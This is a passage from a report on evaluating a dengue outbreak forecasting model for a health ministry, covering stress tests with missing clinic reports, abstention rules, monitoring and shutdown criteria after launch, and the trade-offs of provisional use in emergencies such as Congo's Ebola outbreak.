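| None | 28 | 40 cases |
| 30%, at random | 26 | 43 cases |
| 30%, in unbroken runs of weeks | 22 | 49 cases |
| 30%, from the clinics with most cases | 9 | 27 cases |

The model passes if it still flags at least half of the outbreaks and its intervals widen as the data get worse. It passes with the first two kinds of loss but fails badly with the last, where the remaining clinics report few cases and the model therefore forecasts low numbers with narrower intervals. Better software cannot fully fix this, because the counts that would have revealed the outbreak are not in the data. The test is also limited because only well-reporting districts can supply the true counts needed to check the forecasts, and those districts may differ from remote ones in other ways.

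### When the model should give no forecast

The ministry can still use the model if it stays silent in the conditions where it failed. The rules for abstaining should rely on things that staff can measure before the forecast goes out. The dengue model could abstain in a district when either of these holds:

- Fewer than 60% of clinics reported over the past four weeks.
- Completeness is at least 20 percentage points below the district's average for the previous year.

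The rule about sudden drops catches the dangerous case in the stress test. Removing 30% of the forms from a district with 90% reporting completeness leaves it at 63%, which is above the fixed limit but 27 points below normal. The comparison with the previous year matters because a district that stopped reporting two months ago would otherwise soon look normal. A ministry should add rules for changes that do not show up in completeness figures, such as a new case definition or rainfall beyond anything in the training data.

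Abstention rules can fail by letting bad forecasts through or by removing so many forecasts that the model is no longer useful. In the silent season, these two rules would have removed 1,680 of the 5,600 forecasts (30%). The remaining forecasts covered 69 of the 100 outbreaks, and the model flagged 47 of those 69 (68%), compared with 53% without the rules. This result passes the test, but much of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest districts.

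When there is no forecast for a district, a blank or green square on the map would look like good news, just as a missing report can look like a zero. The screen should instead show a message such as "no forecast: 4 of 10 clinics reported", which should prompt somebody to phone the district. On average, about 60 districts a week would need a call. The ministry should also reserve some mosquito-control teams for these districts, as Greece reserved some border tests for groups of travellers with little data. Otherwise all the teams would go to places that report well, and nearly a third of the outbreaks would get no help.

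The people who use a model may also need rules for when not to use it. CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* lists a lack of capacity for human review among the reasons not to go ahead with a tool. For a forecasting model, that would mean stopping the forecasts when nobody has time to read them critically.

### Monitoring after launch

Passing the tests shows that the model worked with last year's clinics, laboratories and viruses. After launch, the ministry should keep running the seasonal average alongside the model and publish both scores, the coverage of the intervals, reporting completeness and the number of abstentions. It also needs a rule for switching the model off, for example when interval coverage stays below 60% for four weeks in a row or the seasonal average outperforms the model for eight weeks.

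Suppose clinics receive a new rapid test and reported dengue cases jump by 40%, while hospital admissions stay flat. Completeness has not changed, so the model does not abstain. Its forecasts are too low, and coverage falls from 79% to 52%. After four weeks, the ministry goes back to its old alarm rule until the developers have retrained the model. Because the retrained version is in effect a new model, it should run silently beside the old rule before replacing it.

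Once teams respond to the alarms, the ministry can no longer tell a false alarm from a successful response. It could solve this by sending teams to a randomly chosen half of the borderline districts, say those with an outbreak probability between 20% and 30%. The difference in later cases between the two halves would show whether the teams prevent as much illness as the 25% threshold assumes. Few people would lose by this, because at those probabilities the ministry does not know whether a team is worth sending.

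### When there is no time to test

Strict tests can lead to deaths if they delay a useful model. In the dengue example's silent season, when officials did not see the forecasts, the model flagged 53 outbreaks and the old rule flagged 40, with the same number of alarms. If each early response prevents a loss of $40,000, withholding the forecasts cost $520,000. Delay does more harm in a fast epidemic. A six-month silent run that began when Congo declared its Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 would have ended in mid-November, after more than 11,000 confirmed cases. Officials had to decide about beds and staff throughout those months, whether or not a model had been tested.

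That is a strong argument against requiring the full sequence of tests in an emergency, but a weaker one for skipping the tests, because nobody knew in advance that the dengue model would beat the old rule. If it had flagged only 25 outbreaks, using it from the start would have cost $600,000, and the loss would have been hard to notice. Untested projections can also go wrong quickly, as they did in Congo's Ebola epidemic. A ministry that ordered beds to match the six-month projections by Mwenebitu and colleagues would have run short.

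OMB's memorandum allows two exceptions in such cases. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. The officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver must be recertified every year and summarized publicly. The CDC's advice on generative AI is stricter and treats too little time to check the output as a reason not to proceed. That makes sense for a tool that staff can do without, but officials facing an epidemic usually need some estimate of its size.

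Provisional use is a reasonable compromise if the limits are specific. The ministry can name the decision, compare the model with a simple baseline and write the abstention rules within days. A silent run of two or three weeks will reveal gross faults, such as intervals that miss most outcomes or data that arrive after the decision. It won't reveal moderate faults, because forecasts for 200 districts in the same three weeks tend to be wrong together, so they provide much less evidence than 600 independent forecasts. The remaining tests can continue while officials use the model.

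During that time, officials should not withdraw help from a district because its forecast is low. This protects places where cases look low because reports have stopped, although it works less well when supplies are fixed and sending more to one district means sending less to another. The permission should also expire on a set date unless the model has passed by then, because provisional models tend to stay in use. The CDC, for example, kept publishing COVID-19 case forecasts for more than a year after they had failed in the 2020 winter wave.

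Ministries can avoid much of the delay by testing models between emergencies. Campbell notes that planning ahead is best but rare because time and money are short. Crises, Campbell adds, begin with little information and many people demanding urgent action. A June 2026 WHO policy brief recommends running surveillance from several sources continuously in quiet periods so that it is ready to expand. Ministries could do the same with forecasting models, which cost little to run once the data arrive. A ministry with three years of silent dengue forecasts would know in which districts to trust them when the next epidemic began, but it would still know little about how the model would handle a new virus.
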